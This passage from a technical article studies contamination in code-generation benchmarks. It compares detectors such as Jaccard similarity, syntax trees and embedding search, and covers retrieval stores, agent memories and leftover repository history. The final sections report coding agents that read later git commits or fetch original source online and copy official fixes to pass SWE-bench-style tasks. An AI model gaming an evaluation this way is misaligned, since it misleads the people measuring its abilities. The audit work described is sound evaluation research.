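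Jaccard similarity also works badly when the documents differ greatly in length. If a file with 1,000 different shingles contains the whole 24-shingle target, J is only 24/1,000, or 0.024. The leakage ratio avoids this problem because it divides by the test item's size alone.

### Syntax trees

A parser converts code into a syntax tree, which records how the code's loops, conditions and assignments are arranged. A detector can compare two trees while ignoring the names in them, so it catches a copy whose names have been changed.

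Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, combined this method with edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They scaled both measures from 0 to 100 and kept the higher score. They used Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in programming courses, for the syntax trees.

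Edit distance and syntax comparison each found copies that the other missed. One MBPP solution checks whether all the items in a list are different. A function in the training data called `is_simple` does the same for a variable called `graph`, and its similarity score was 79 by edit distance and 93 by syntax. Another training file contained a solution with nearly every line commented out. It scored 91 by edit distance and 0 by syntax because a parser ignores comments, although a language model can still read the solution in them.

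Syntax comparison can also rank candidates in the wrong order. For an MBPP problem about counting the positive numbers in a list, a function that counts values less than or equal to zero scored 100. A function that counts the positive values in a dictionary, which is much closer to a correct answer, scored 73.

The method is also slow. Riddell and colleagues estimated that comparing MBPP with only the Python files in The Stack, a large collection of GitHub code, would take 520,000 processor hours, or about 59 years on one processor. They therefore ranked programs by edit distance and compared syntax only for the top 500 per problem. A copy with very different names could rank below the top 500 and be left out of the syntax comparison.

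The Java translation also goes undetected, because Java's parser produces a different kind of tree. Riddell and colleagues note that the models may have seen similar programs in other languages, which their search didn't cover.

### Embeddings followed by a judgment

An embedding search can find a translation that shares little text with the target. Yang, Chiang and colleagues used embedding search in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) to find the training documents most similar to each test item. They then asked a strong language model, such as GPT-4, whether each document was a rephrased version of the item.

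They tested this detector and several simpler ones on pairs of HumanEval problems. Half the pairs were an original problem and its rewritten version, and the other half were random. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged pairs that are real matches with the share of real matches the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 here.

| Detector | Rewritten in Python | Translated into C | Translated into JavaScript |
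|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-grams | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeLlama embeddings | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| Multi-QA BERT embeddings | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Embeddings, then a language model's judgment | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

The zeros for shared n-grams are partly a result of the design, because the rewriting procedure that Yang and colleagues describe generates a new version whenever a detector, such as an n-gram search, still flags the old one. The random pairs make the judge's task easier than it would be in a real search, where the judge gets the most similar documents in the collection, including functions like `sum_odd`, and will probably make more mistakes.

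Some developers now use this approach routinely. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a filter for training data that selects candidates by exact overlap and by embeddings, then has a language model check them. The filter removed 0.09% of the samples, but these matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. A collection can therefore expose many test items even if very few of its documents are contaminated.

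*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found the same imbalance in the training data of Olmo, a family of open models. Documents equivalent in meaning to a test item were rare, but most test items had at least one. The paper also reproduced several published filters, which removed few of these documents.

### Running the stored code

The last method is to run each function from the store on the test item's tests. This catches the renamed copy and any other complete solution, however different its code looks. To check the Java translation, the evaluator needs either the tests in Java or a program that passes inputs and outputs between the two languages. HumanEval-X, an extension of HumanEval, provides solutions and tests in five languages.

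A function in the retrieval store can pass the benchmark's tests even if its programmer never saw the benchmark. Whether someone copied the item may matter for training data, but a working solution in a retrieval store gives the model the answer either way.

Running retrieved code against the target's tests misses explanations in prose, commented-out solutions, and fragments that don't run. It also misses `sum_odd`, even though it reveals nearly all of the answer. Weak tests can produce the opposite error, because wrong code passes them.

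The next table shows how each method handles the example. The entries for syntax trees and judgment are what we would expect from the studies above, and the other entries follow from the code.

| Detector | Renamed copy | Java translation | `sum_odd` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash after normalising layout and comments | Missed | Missed | Not flagged |
| Shared run of 13 tokens | Missed | Missed | Flagged |
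| Jaccard of at least 0.7, original names | Missed | Missed | Not flagged |
| Jaccard of at least 0.7, placeholders | Caught | Missed | Flagged |
| Syntax tree | Caught | Missed | Probably flagged |
| Embeddings, then judgment | Caught | Caught | Depends on the judge's instructions |
| Running the item's tests | Caught | Caught | Not flagged |

### Choosing a threshold

A strict threshold leaves leaked solutions in the store, which raises the target-absent score and understates the inflation. If the threshold is loose, it deletes legitimate documents that would have helped, so the target-absent score falls and the comparison overstates the inflation.

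Riddell and colleagues' results for HumanEval show the effect of lowering the threshold. They removed the problems whose solutions had a close match in The Stack and recalculated the score of StarCoderBase-15.5B, a model trained on that collection.

| Problems removed | Share of HumanEval removed | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30.5% |
| Match of 100 | 18.9% | 22.6% |
| Match above 90 | 39.6% | 15.2% |
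| Match above 80 | 63.4% | 20.0% |

The score rises again in the last row. The percentages imply that the model solved 15 of the 34 problems with a best match between 90 and 100, but only 3 of the 39 with a best match between 80 and 90. The matches in the lower group evidently didn't help, so a threshold of 80 mostly removed problems that only looked contaminated.

Short functions are especially likely to match by chance. For example, there are few ways to write HumanEval's one-line function that returns the decimal part of a number. Allamanis's minimum of 20 names per file avoids such matches but excludes many benchmark solutions. *K2-Horizon* instead requires a closer match for short items, which keeps them in the search. Riddell and colleagues found no clear relationship between a solution's length and its similarity score on MBPP, but most MBPP solutions are short.

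Embedding thresholds are hard to set because unrelated documents can also score highly. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026), which describes a retrieval system for mathematics, is unusual in reporting a search of the retrieval store itself. The developers removed documents with a similarity above 0.90 to a test question, then checked 500 questions from each of two benchmarks. The closest remaining document scored 0.898, and they concluded that no near-duplicates were left.

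This conclusion is too strong, because the check used the same measure and threshold as the filter. It could show that the filter worked as intended, but not that 0.90 was the right threshold. On average, the closest remaining document to a question scored about 0.84 to 0.87, so a fairly ordinary match could score only a few hundredths below a deleted near-duplicate. Having a person or a model read the closest matches would have been a better test.

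### Three searches for HumanEval

Three of these studies searched for HumanEval's 164 problems in The Stack or in StarCoder's training data, which comes from The Stack. Their results differ by a factor of ten.

| Study | What counted as a match | HumanEval problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Jaccard of at least 0.7, confirmed by people | 3 (1.8%) |
| Riddell and colleagues | Perfect score on edit distance or syntax | 31 (18.9%) |
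| Yang and colleagues | Similar embedding, then a language model's judgment | 31 (18.9%) |

Yang and colleagues searched only a 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack, while Riddell and colleagues searched about 60 gigabytes. The matching totals of 31 problems are therefore probably a coincidence, and the two sets may differ.

Zhou and colleagues probably found so few because StarCoder's training data consists of whole files, and Jaccard similarity is low when a long file contains a short solution. The other two counts may be too high. Riddell and colleagues acknowledge that some of their perfect matches are wrong, and Yang and colleagues count common exercises, such as adding the numbers from 1 to n, that someone could easily have written independently.

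Zhou and colleagues conclude that leakage is generally minimal, averaging 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. These figures are probably too low for benchmarks made up of short functions. But QuixBugs inflates the Python average, contributing more than half of it because all 40 of its programs leaked. Across all the Python benchmarks, 606 of about 46,000 items leaked, or 1.3%. The paper also lists the leakage in APPS as 10.8%, but 108 of 10,000 problems is 1.1%.

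This study also reports that StarCoder-7B scored 4.9 times as high on leaked APPS problems as on the others (4.4% versus 0.9%), but the gap is based on very few successes. The smallest numbers that fit the published percentages are 45 leaked test problems, of which the model solved six, each in only one of three attempts.

Riddell and colleagues have stronger evidence that leaked solutions raise scores. StarCoderBase-15.5B solved 71.2% of the MBPP problems with a perfect match in its training data and 33.8% of the others. To check whether the matched problems were easier, they looked at CodeGen-NL-16B, which was trained on a different collection. It scored 11.5% on the same matched problems and 19.6% on MBPP as a whole, so the matched problems were probably harder, if anything. They couldn't separate the effects of leakage and difficulty as well on HumanEval, because most of the problems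 with a match in one collection also had a match in the other.

### Applying these results to a retrieval store

A near-duplicate usually has a stronger effect in a retrieval store than in training data, because the retriever can put it in the model's prompt. StarCoderBase-15.5B solved 64.5% of the HumanEval problems that had a perfect match in its training data. StarCoder2-7B, a newer but smaller model, solved 94.5% of HumanEval when the solutions were in its prompt. StarCoderBase also failed some problems that had ten or more similar solutions in its training data, whereas a single copy in a store is enough if the retriever finds it.

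Training on translated solutions also raises scores. Yang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-7B scored 32.9% on HumanEval without such training, 67.7% after training on solutions rewritten in Python, 45.7% after training on C translations, and 59.8% after training on translations into five languages. An n-gram filter would have removed none of this material.

A retrieval database is easier to search thoroughly than training data because only the top-ranked documents matter. If the retriever returns ten documents for each of HumanEval's 164 problems, a person or model has 1,640 problem-document pairs to judge, plus any documents that move up the ranking after others are deleted.

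### A store with solutions in 13 languages

*Across Programming Language Silos* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies whether retrieving code in one programming language helps a model write in another. It uses 13,910 test items across 13 languages. Each item has a description, tests and a reference solution, and the reference solutions also serve as the retrieval store. A language model wrote the missing solutions, and the researchers kept those that passed the tests. Each query has 13 gold documents, one per language, that solve the same problem.

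When the store and the task used the same language, the store contained the target. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the retrieved code a "direct answer" and treating these runs as an upper bound. When the languages differed, the store held only documents in the other language, which excluded the target but not that language's solution to the same problem. None of the study's four settings removes all 13 solutions.

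The researchers first tested the effect without a retriever by putting one HumanEval-X solution directly into the prompt. The table gives the average pass@1 of three models trained on many languages.

| Language of the task | No solution (%) | Solution in the same language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | 54.27 | 95.53 |
| Go | 42.68 | 97.15 |
| Java | 61.79 | 98.78 |
| JavaScript | 58.33 | 95.33 |
| Python | 59.35 | 92.48 |

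Solutions in a different language improved these models' scores by an average of 12.84%. That is about a sixth of the average gain from solutions in the same language if the figure is relative, or about a third if it is in percentage points. Java solutions helped most, with an average gain of 15.75%, and Python solutions least, with 7.72%. Two models trained mainly on Python gained only 3.06% from solutions in other languages.

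When the store contained the target, the full system, with a retriever and all 13 languages, also raised the average score of the three multilingual models from 57.67% to 94.06%. Removing the natural-language comments from the stored code lowered this only to 89.65%, so the retriever could often find the answer without a matching description. The two Python-focused models solved 7.73% of the Go problems without retrieval and 83.31% with Go solutions in the store. They could write very little Go on their own, so nearly all of that gain must come from copying.

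Zhu and colleagues also put errors into the stored solutions, for example by replacing "equal to" with "not equal to". These errors did much more damage when the stored solutions were in the same programming language as the task. This is probably because the models copied code in the same language, errors included, but had to rework code in another language and relied on it less.

Whether a solution in another language counts as help or leakage depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If the task is to move an existing Java program to Go, the Java program is part of the assignment. If the task is to solve a programming problem in Go, a Java solution reveals the algorithm and the special cases, leaving only the translation. That is leakage on a benchmark meant to measure problem solving, even though it inflates scores less than a Go solution would.

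A gain from retrieving solutions to similar problems is legitimate as long as none of those problems is the test problem in different words. A programmer who has solved similar problems has the same advantage. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) tested six models on CodeContests and found that retrieving problems similar to the test problem worked better than retrieving random problems or none.

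To measure how much retrieval in another language helps when it doesn't give away the answer, Zhu and colleagues would need to remove all 13 solutions to the current problem from the store and keep the solutions to other problems. If they then restored only the Java solution, the change in score would be the inflation from the translation.

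## Stores built from the project under test

A coding assistant usually searches the project it is working on. To imitate this, benchmark designers take a real repository, remove a piece of code and let the system search the rest. The target therefore starts out in the store, alongside code written to work with it. Some agents also search records of bugs they worked on earlier, often in the same project, and these records can contain the fix.

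### Cutting a repository into windows

*RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a code-completion system of this kind and a benchmark for it, RepoEval. In one part of the benchmark, the system fills in 1,600 missing lines and 1,600 missing calls to functions defined in the same repository. These come from eight Python repositories and are scored by exact match. In the other part, it fills in 373 missing function bodies of 3 to 30 lines from six smaller repositories, whose unit tests check the results. All 14 repositories date from 2022 or later, after the tested models' training data ended, which limits training contamination.

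RepoCoder builds its store by sliding a window down each file, 10 lines at a time, and saving the lines at every position as a document. The window is 20 lines long for filling in missing lines and calls, and 50 for function bodies. The query is the last 20 or 50 lines before the gap, and the retriever ranks the windows by the Jaccard similarity between their tokens and the query's. The prompt includes up to 10 windows.

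Because the windows overlap, deleting one document does not remove the answer. Suppose 20-line windows start at lines 1, 11, 21 and so on, and the model must predict line 105. That line appears in windows 91–110 and 101–120. The first shares 14 lines with the query and then continues with the answer, so it would rank near the top. With 50-line windows starting at the same lines, a missing function body at lines 101–130 overlaps seven windows, three of which contain all of it. Blanking out the missing code before cutting the file into windows avoids the problem.

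When Zhang and colleagues describe the store, they don't say what they removed before indexing. Their scores suggest that windows containing the answer seldom reached the model, at least when it was completing lines and calls. GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced 55.31% of the missing lines exactly. If its prompt had regularly contained a window like 91–110, it could have found the last line before the gap in that window and copied the line after it, and would surely have scored much higher.

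The scores are less informative about the code around the gap. RepoEval uses complete copies of the repositories from January 2023, so a store built from them can include code from further down the same file, later files that call the missing function, and its unit tests. Every function-body item has such tests, because Zhang and colleagues chose functions covered by tests. A test often gives an input and the expected output, which a programmer would have only if the tests were written before the function. Researchers who reuse RepoEval may build the store differently, and in CodeRAG-Bench it probably contained the missing functions themselves.

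In *CrossCodeEval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023) remove test items instead of documents. In each of their 9,928 items, a model must complete one statement that uses a class, function or variable from another file in the project. To find such statements, they replace everything a file imports from the project with empty classes and run a tool that checks code without executing it. Any name that the tool reports as undefined must come from another file. They discard an item if its missing text appears verbatim in another source file in the project, or if a small model, StarCoderBase-1B, can complete it exactly from the current file alone.

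The verbatim check covers the whole repository and does not change the index. But the missing text averages only 12 to 17 tokens, depending on the programming language, and the check would miss a copy with one different argument name.

### Answers in the query

The query can contain the target even when the store does not, and both papers include a setting that does this deliberately. In RepoCoder's "oracle" setting, the query for a missing line consists of the 10 lines before the gap plus the correct line. For "retrieval with reference", Ding and colleagues append the correct completion to the existing code and search with the last 10 lines of the result. In both settings, the model receives only the documents that the search returns, never the correct code directly.

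The table gives GPT-3.5-turbo's exact match, in per cent, on both benchmarks.

| Test set | No retrieval | Ordinary query | Query with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoEval, lines | 40.56 | 55.31 | 57.75 |
| RepoEval, calls | 34.06 | 47.69 | 50.13 |
| CrossCodeEval, Python | 4.88 | 10.77 | 15.72 |
| CrossCodeEval, Java | 12.30 | 19.12 | 22.72 |
| CrossCodeEval, TypeScript | 6.38 | 10.94 | 14.15 |
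| CrossCodeEval, C# | 3.56 | 11.82 | 17.65 |

Putting the answer in the query makes the gain from retrieval look about a sixth larger on RepoEval and 53 to 84% larger on CrossCodeEval. The difference probably comes from how Ding and colleagues chose CrossCodeEval's items. Each missing statement contains the file's first use of a name from elsewhere in the project, so the code before the gap often gives a keyword search little to match. Adding the answer to the query gives the search that name.

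Both papers use the last column to estimate how much a better query could help, and neither presents it as an achievement. Ding and colleagues point out that a real user can't search with a completion that doesn't exist yet. RepoCoder's own method tries to improve the query without using the answer. It lets the model draft the missing code, adds the draft to the query and searches again. On missing lines, this raised GPT-3.5-turbo to 57.00% by the third round, about 70% of the way from the ordinary query's score to the oracle's.

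"Upper bound" is also a loose term for this setting, because another way of choosing context can do better, as happened on REPOCOD, a harder benchmark of whole functions. The setting measures what one retriever finds when its query resembles the answer, and the most similar code isn't always the most useful.

### Known dependencies and similar functions

*Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces REPOCOD, a benchmark of 980 functions from 11 popular Python projects. The projects average 2,610 files, and about 314 of the developers' own tests check each function. The model receives the function's signature and description, and the retrieval store contains complete functions from the project.

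Liang and colleagues compared ordinary retrieval with two settings that use information from the reference solution. In one, they gave the model the functions the solution calls, along with the last 1,024 tokens of code before the gap. In the other, they added the solution to the dense retriever's query. The table gives pass@1 in per cent. "Self-contained" functions use no other code from the project.

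| Context | GPT-4o, all | GPT-4o, self-contained | GPT-4o-mini, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 23.6 | 6.2 |
| BM25 | 27.3 | 39.3 | 15.1 |
| Dense retrieval | 27.0 | 44.6 | 15.0 |
| The rest of the current file | 26.8 | 39.3 | 18.7 |
| Functions the solution calls | 22.8 | 35.1 | 16.5 |
| Dense retrieval, solution in the query | 28.6 | 45.2 | 15.8 |

Searching with the solution raised GPT-4o's score by only 1.6 points, or about 16 functions. Liang and colleagues explain that the descriptions, all longer than ten lines, already made good queries, so 75% of the top 30 results were the same with and without the solution. The low score also indicates that the target was not in the store. If it had been, a search with the solution's full text would have ranked it first, and GPT-4o could have copied it. For GPT-4o-mini, searching with the solution, supposedly the best case, scored 2.9 points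 lower than supplying just the rest of the current file.

Knowing which functions to call is valuable, and a programmer wouldn't have that information in advance, but it helped GPT-4o less than ordinary retrieval did. Liang and colleagues conclude that dependencies alone are not the best context. Dense retrieval also raised GPT-4o's score by 21 points on self-contained functions, which have no dependencies in the project to retrieve, so the help must have come from functions that resemble the target or show the project's conventions. In a large library, the closest match may be the same operation written for another data type, much like the "DemuxerStream" function that REDCODER edited into its target.

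### Freezing the project and screening the queries

Answers can also get into queries by accident, especially when a benchmark takes its queries from development records. A pull request, a set of changes that a developer submits for review, describes finished work, so its text may name the changed files or quote the new code.

*Agent Retrieval Bench*, published in July 2026, freezes its store before the change and also screens its queries for such leaks. The release checks found no exact file paths, raw patches or fixing-commit identifiers in the queries of its 345 file-finding samples, and no machine-generated review comments that might give the answer away. Another 82 samples have no correct file, to test whether a system recognises when the project doesn't contain what it needs.

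The checks look for exact leaks, so a query can pass them and still point strongly to the answer. The benchmark's developers classified 287 of the samples by how the query relates to the correct file. In 96, the main connection was direct, with the query sharing words with the file's path or with names in its code. That isn't necessarily a flaw, since real requests often mention the thing they are about, but a result of zero exact paths is weak evidence of how hard the search is.

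Some queries also contain part of the later work on purpose. In 58 samples, the query includes one edit from the real change, and the task is to find the other files it affects. In another 101, the developers took the tests that came with a fix, ran them on the unfixed code and used the error output as the query. This is reasonable when the agent only has to find files. If someone reused the first group to test whether a model can write the whole change, the query would already contain part of that change.

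Freezing the store at the base commit protects only the repository. An agent may have other, unfrozen stores, such as later commits left in the test container or a memory of its previous tasks.

### A memory that holds earlier fixes

An agent's memory usually starts as trajectories, which are complete records of what it read, ran and edited on past tasks. If one of those tasks involved the same bug as the test item, the trajectory from that task may contain a working fix.

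In *SWE-Exp*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built such a memory from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues whose fixes people have checked. They ran an existing agent on the issues and had a language model turn each trajectory into short lessons on understanding the problem and changing the code. For a new issue, the system finds the 10 stored issues with the most similar type of error, and a language model picks one to use.

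The lessons draw on more than the agent's own work. One, from an issue in the documentation tool Sphinx, includes the words "The golden patch reveals that the solution was to modify the role assignment". The golden patch is the developers' official fix, so the memory can describe a correct fix even when the agent failed to find it. A search for shared code would miss this lesson because it is written in prose.

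Chen, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that several issues from one repository may concern closely related or identical faulty code. To prevent leakage, they exclude records from the current issue's repository that are later than the issue. Earlier records from that repository and records of any date from other repositories stay available.

This rule can still allow a record that reveals most of the fix. Suppose a user opens issue A because a function called `parse_date` rejects 29 February. A month after the developers fix it, someone opens issue B about the same problem in `parse_datetime`, which contains a copy of the faulty code. The rule allows A's record because it is earlier, but that record contains B's fix except for the name of the function.

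Dates can also cause a problem because developers don't always fix issues in the order users report them. If users report issue A in March and issue B in April, but the developers fix B in May and A in June, A's official fix doesn't exist yet when they fix B. Chen, Lin and colleagues don't specify which dates they compare. The safe comparison is between the date developers merged A's fix and the date of the code the agent receives for B.

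Their results suggest that such leaks had little effect on the overall score. With DeepSeek-V3, the system solved 37.8% of the issues without a stored lesson and 42.0% with one, a gain of 21 issues. When the researchers replaced the lessons with the text of the past issue and its official patch, the score fell to 36.0%. If the retrieved records had often contained the target, supplying the patches should have raised the score sharply.

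This doesn't rule out a few cases, which would matter because the whole gain is 21 issues. Rerunning the test without records from the same repository would settle the question, but the published ablations don't include that run. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the system scored 73.0% and the agent it extends scored 70.8%. That 11-issue difference includes the effects of both the memory and splitting the work between two agents.

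### Related tasks with a labelled record

For the benchmark in *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Hu and Wu (2026) recorded an agent's work on the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, then followed references between issues and pull requests to find 99 related tasks. Each new task has a label that identifies the related record.

For 25 tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, the official fix is the same as the one for the related stored task, so a successful stored run contains a working solution. In 11 of these cases, one pull request resolved several issues, only one of which was in SWE-bench Lite. In another 11, the pull request mentioned a further issue that it also resolved, and in 3, one issue mentioned another that shared its pull request. Zhu, Hu and Wu did not check which stored runs had succeeded.

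*REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, October 2026) uses the same 99 tasks, under the name SWE-ContextBench Lite. Its system condenses each trajectory into a document of about 270 tokens that describes where the fault was, what caused it, how the agent fixed it and how it checked the fix. The agent reads the most relevant document at the start. The first time a test or other check fails, not counting tests the agent wrote, the agent also receives the edits from the stored run. The system removes these edits after one step.

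Both studies used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with different agent software. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 99 in each run.

| What the agent received | Zhu, Hu and Wu | REM study |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 26 | 23, 26, 25 |
| Summary of an unrelated record | – | 23 |
| Summary of the labelled record | 34 | 23 |
| Full labelled record | 27 | 24 |
| Labelled record as a structured document | – | 26 |
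| Summary the agent chose itself | 22 | 24 |
| Full record the agent chose itself | 26 | 22 |
| REM | – | 27, 29, 26 |

In the first study, a summary of the labelled record led to eight more tasks being solved. In the second, it led to no more and did no better than a summary of an unrelated record. REM solved 27.6% of the tasks on average, compared with 24.9% without memory. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues note that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.22) and rely instead on REM's higher score in each of the three runs. REM also used 17% fewer tokens, weighted by price.

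The 25 tasks with a shared fix make these small gains surprising. If all 25 stored runs had succeeded, and the agent could solve 90% of those tasks with the record and 25% without it, it would solve about 16 more tasks with the record. No form of the labelled record in the REM study came close to that gain. Zhu, Hu and Wu's gain of eight is half as large, although it could in principle come entirely from these tasks. Neither paper reports separate results for them.

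Many of the stored runs may have failed, although the REM paper describes all 300 as solved. The agent may also have missed some fixes. A full record is more than 100,000 tokens long, and in the REM study the agent's file reader returned only about half of it. If the missing half was the end, the agent never saw the final edits. However, the agent solved 26.9% of the tasks with REM's short document alone, and adding the stored run's edits after a failed check raised this by only 0.7 points, which suggests that usable fixes were rare.

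The stronger models' results also suggest that the documents did not contain working fixes, which would probably have raised their scores. With the labelled document, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47 tasks to 42 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52 to 50, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 20 to 23. These are single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues suggest that the document displaces the reasoning of models that would have found the fault anyway.

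All the labelled records come from the same repository as their tasks, and the REM study did not measure how closely the stored patches resemble the official fixes. Some of the records are later than their tasks. For example, the label for scikit-learn tasks 25365 and 25763 points to number 26323, which is later because GitHub assigns these numbers in order. SWE-Exp's rule would have excluded that record, but it is missing from the released memory, so it couldn't affect the scores.

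### When a past fix is fair help

Once developers merge a fix, it is part of the code, so a later task in the same project can't have the same patch as its target unless the developers undid the fix or were working on a separate branch. A memory limited to fixes merged before the task's base commit can therefore contain a close template for the target, but hardly ever the target itself.

The `parse_date` record is such a template if the developers merged its fix in time. A maintainer who had just repaired one function would quickly recognise the same fault in the other, and an agent that does so is using its memory properly. Its score then measures how well it maintains a project it already knows, so comparing that score with the score of an agent that has no memory is a poor way to tell which is better at repairing unfamiliar code.

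When one pull request resolves two issues, a record of successfully solving the first contains the answer to the second. Programmers would rarely remember a finished fix while working on code that still lacks it, because merging the pull request fixes both bugs. Recognising that two reports describe the same bug is a useful skill, but a benchmark can test it by asking for the matching report.

An evaluator can often check whether a record contains the target by applying the stored run's final patch to the new task's starting code and running the new task's tests. If they pass, the record holds a working solution, whatever its date. This check misses lessons written in prose, like the one about Sphinx, which a person or a language model has to read. Checking the 25 tasks in SWE-ContextBench that share a pull request with their stored task would take 25 test runs.

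## Coding agents that can reach the published fix

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks give a coding agent a bug that a project's developers have already fixed. The official fix is usually public, and it passes the benchmark's tests because the benchmark's builders exclude any bug whose fix fails them. The project's history and the open web therefore act as unintended retrieval databases that contain the answer.

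### How the fix stays within reach

Each task comes with a container image, a packaged computer system with the project already installed. The image's builders reset the project's files to the base commit. But Git, which records the project's changes, stores them in a separate folder, and resetting the files doesn't delete the later commits from it. Unless someone removes those commits, the agent gets both the faulty code and a complete copy of the fix.

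Even after the fix is removed from the container, an agent with web access can find it on the project's GitHub page, which still shows the bug report, the pull request that fixed the bug and the current source code.

Meta reported the problem for SWE-bench Verified in 2025. According to Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, the benchmark's maintainers responded by removing later history from their images, and they did more cleaning in early 2026. (OpenAI later retired SWE-bench Verified for other reasons, namely flawed tests and training contamination.)

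The repair didn't reach everyone, because evaluators may keep their own copies of the images, and the copies Cursor used were older than the repair. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) inspected the containers for SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in languages other than Python, and found the official fixes still inside. The code that built those images cleaned only Python projects. For the rest, it cut the link to the online copy of the project but left the local history complete.

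### Scores with and without later history

Zheng and colleagues then measured how much the leftover history had helped. They ran one agent program, OpenClaw, with eight models on all 300 tasks, first with the original images and then with all commits after the base commit removed. Their standard setup also blocks the network, apart from the connection to the model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the history. Without the later commits, Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points (24 tasks), Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0, and none of the eight models scored higher.

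Each of these scores comes from a single run, and agents don't solve exactly the same tasks every time. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, published figures that allow a rough estimate of this variation. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)² = p + p(1 − p)

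The gap between the two-attempt score and the one-attempt score is therefore the average of p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single attempt. For Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public tasks that need larger changes, the two scores are 63.10% and 57.45%, so the average is 0.0565. The difference between two runs of 300 tasks would then have a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.0565 / 300) ≈ 0.019

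or 1.9 points. If results on SWE-bench Multilingual vary about as much, Qwen's loss could easily be chance, Kimi's probably isn't, and Opus 4.7's almost certainly isn't.

Gupta and colleagues ran their own test on SWE-Bench Pro, comparing the public containers with copies that had the same files but no later commits or development branches. They switched the network off in both. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks on which a successful run displayed the exact commit with the official fix.

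| Model | Later history removed (%) | Public containers (%) | Loss (points) | Fix displayed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 50.58 | 57.45 | 6.87 | 4.67 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.01 | 53.67 | 3.66 | 4.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.58 | 59.90 | 3.32 | 5.33 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.45 | 58.57 | 1.12 | 0.00 |
| Opus 4.5 | 53.70 | 54.58 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50.10 | 50.15 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.50 | 54.00 | −0.50 | 0.21 |

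In the full comparison, the scores of ten of the 13 models changed by about a point or less. With five runs per model, chance would produce differences of around half a point, so most of those ten show no measurable effect. The leak does affect the other three and changes their order. On the public containers, Opus 4.6 leads its predecessor, Opus 4.5, by 2.9 points. Without the later history, it trails by 3.1 points and drops from third place to eighth.

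Gupta and colleagues point out that the last column is a minimum, because an agent can learn the fix from the history without displaying that exact commit. This probably explains why Opus 4.6 lost more points than the column accounts for. GPT-5.4, by contrast, lost only 3.32 points, although its successful runs displayed the fix on 5.33% of tasks. If those were the only tasks where it learned the fix from the history, it would have solved about 38% of them without it.

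Gupta and colleagues also tested four open Qwen models and added a third condition in which they prompted the agent to read the project's history before editing.

| Model | Later history removed (%) | Public containers (%) | Public containers, told to read the history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 43.39 | 57.75 | 64.51 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 49.68 | 51.40 | 66.81 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.68 | 47.44 | 55.51 |
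| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 45.22 | 46.70 | 48.91 |

Qwen3-Coder Next lost 14.4 points when the later history was removed, twice as much as Opus 4.6 did. Gupta and colleagues also report that, with this model, their own agent software beats the developer's published score of 44.3% by more than 13 points, but it only matches that score once the later history is removed.

Qwen3.6 27B gained less than 2 points from the leak under the ordinary prompt, but in the third condition, which told it to read the history, it scored 17.1 points above its clean score. Programmers are normally advised to read a file's history before changing it, so an evaluator could add such an instruction without considering leaks. Some of the 17.1 points may come from legitimate use of the earlier history. Separating that help from the effect of the leak would require a run with the same instruction but the later history removed,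 which the paper doesn't report.

### Scores with the network open and closed

Che, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested the other route in *GameLogicBench*, a benchmark of 72 tasks in Godot, an open-source game engine. In 23 of the tasks, the agent has to build a component inside an existing project. In one of these, it has to rebuild the code that moves a character in a public animation kit. The researchers removed the working code from the project, but the task description names the kit, and the original code is still online.

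The benchmark's official scores come from runs with the network blocked. For a separate audit, Che and colleagues ran five combinations of model and agent software on the 23 project tasks with the network open. They searched the trajectories for web addresses, queries and commands, then read what each request had returned. Four of the five combinations had retrieved source code from the original projects, and a manual review found direct copying. All four scored higher with the network open.

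The copying is well documented, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Each of the 23 tasks is worth 4.3 points. When Che and colleagues ran three combinations repeatedly on all 72 tasks, the scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points, which would be roughly 7 points on 23 tasks. An open network also gives the agent access to Godot's documentation, which is a legitimate source. In addition, only the prompts for the closed runs included a note that there was no internet access.

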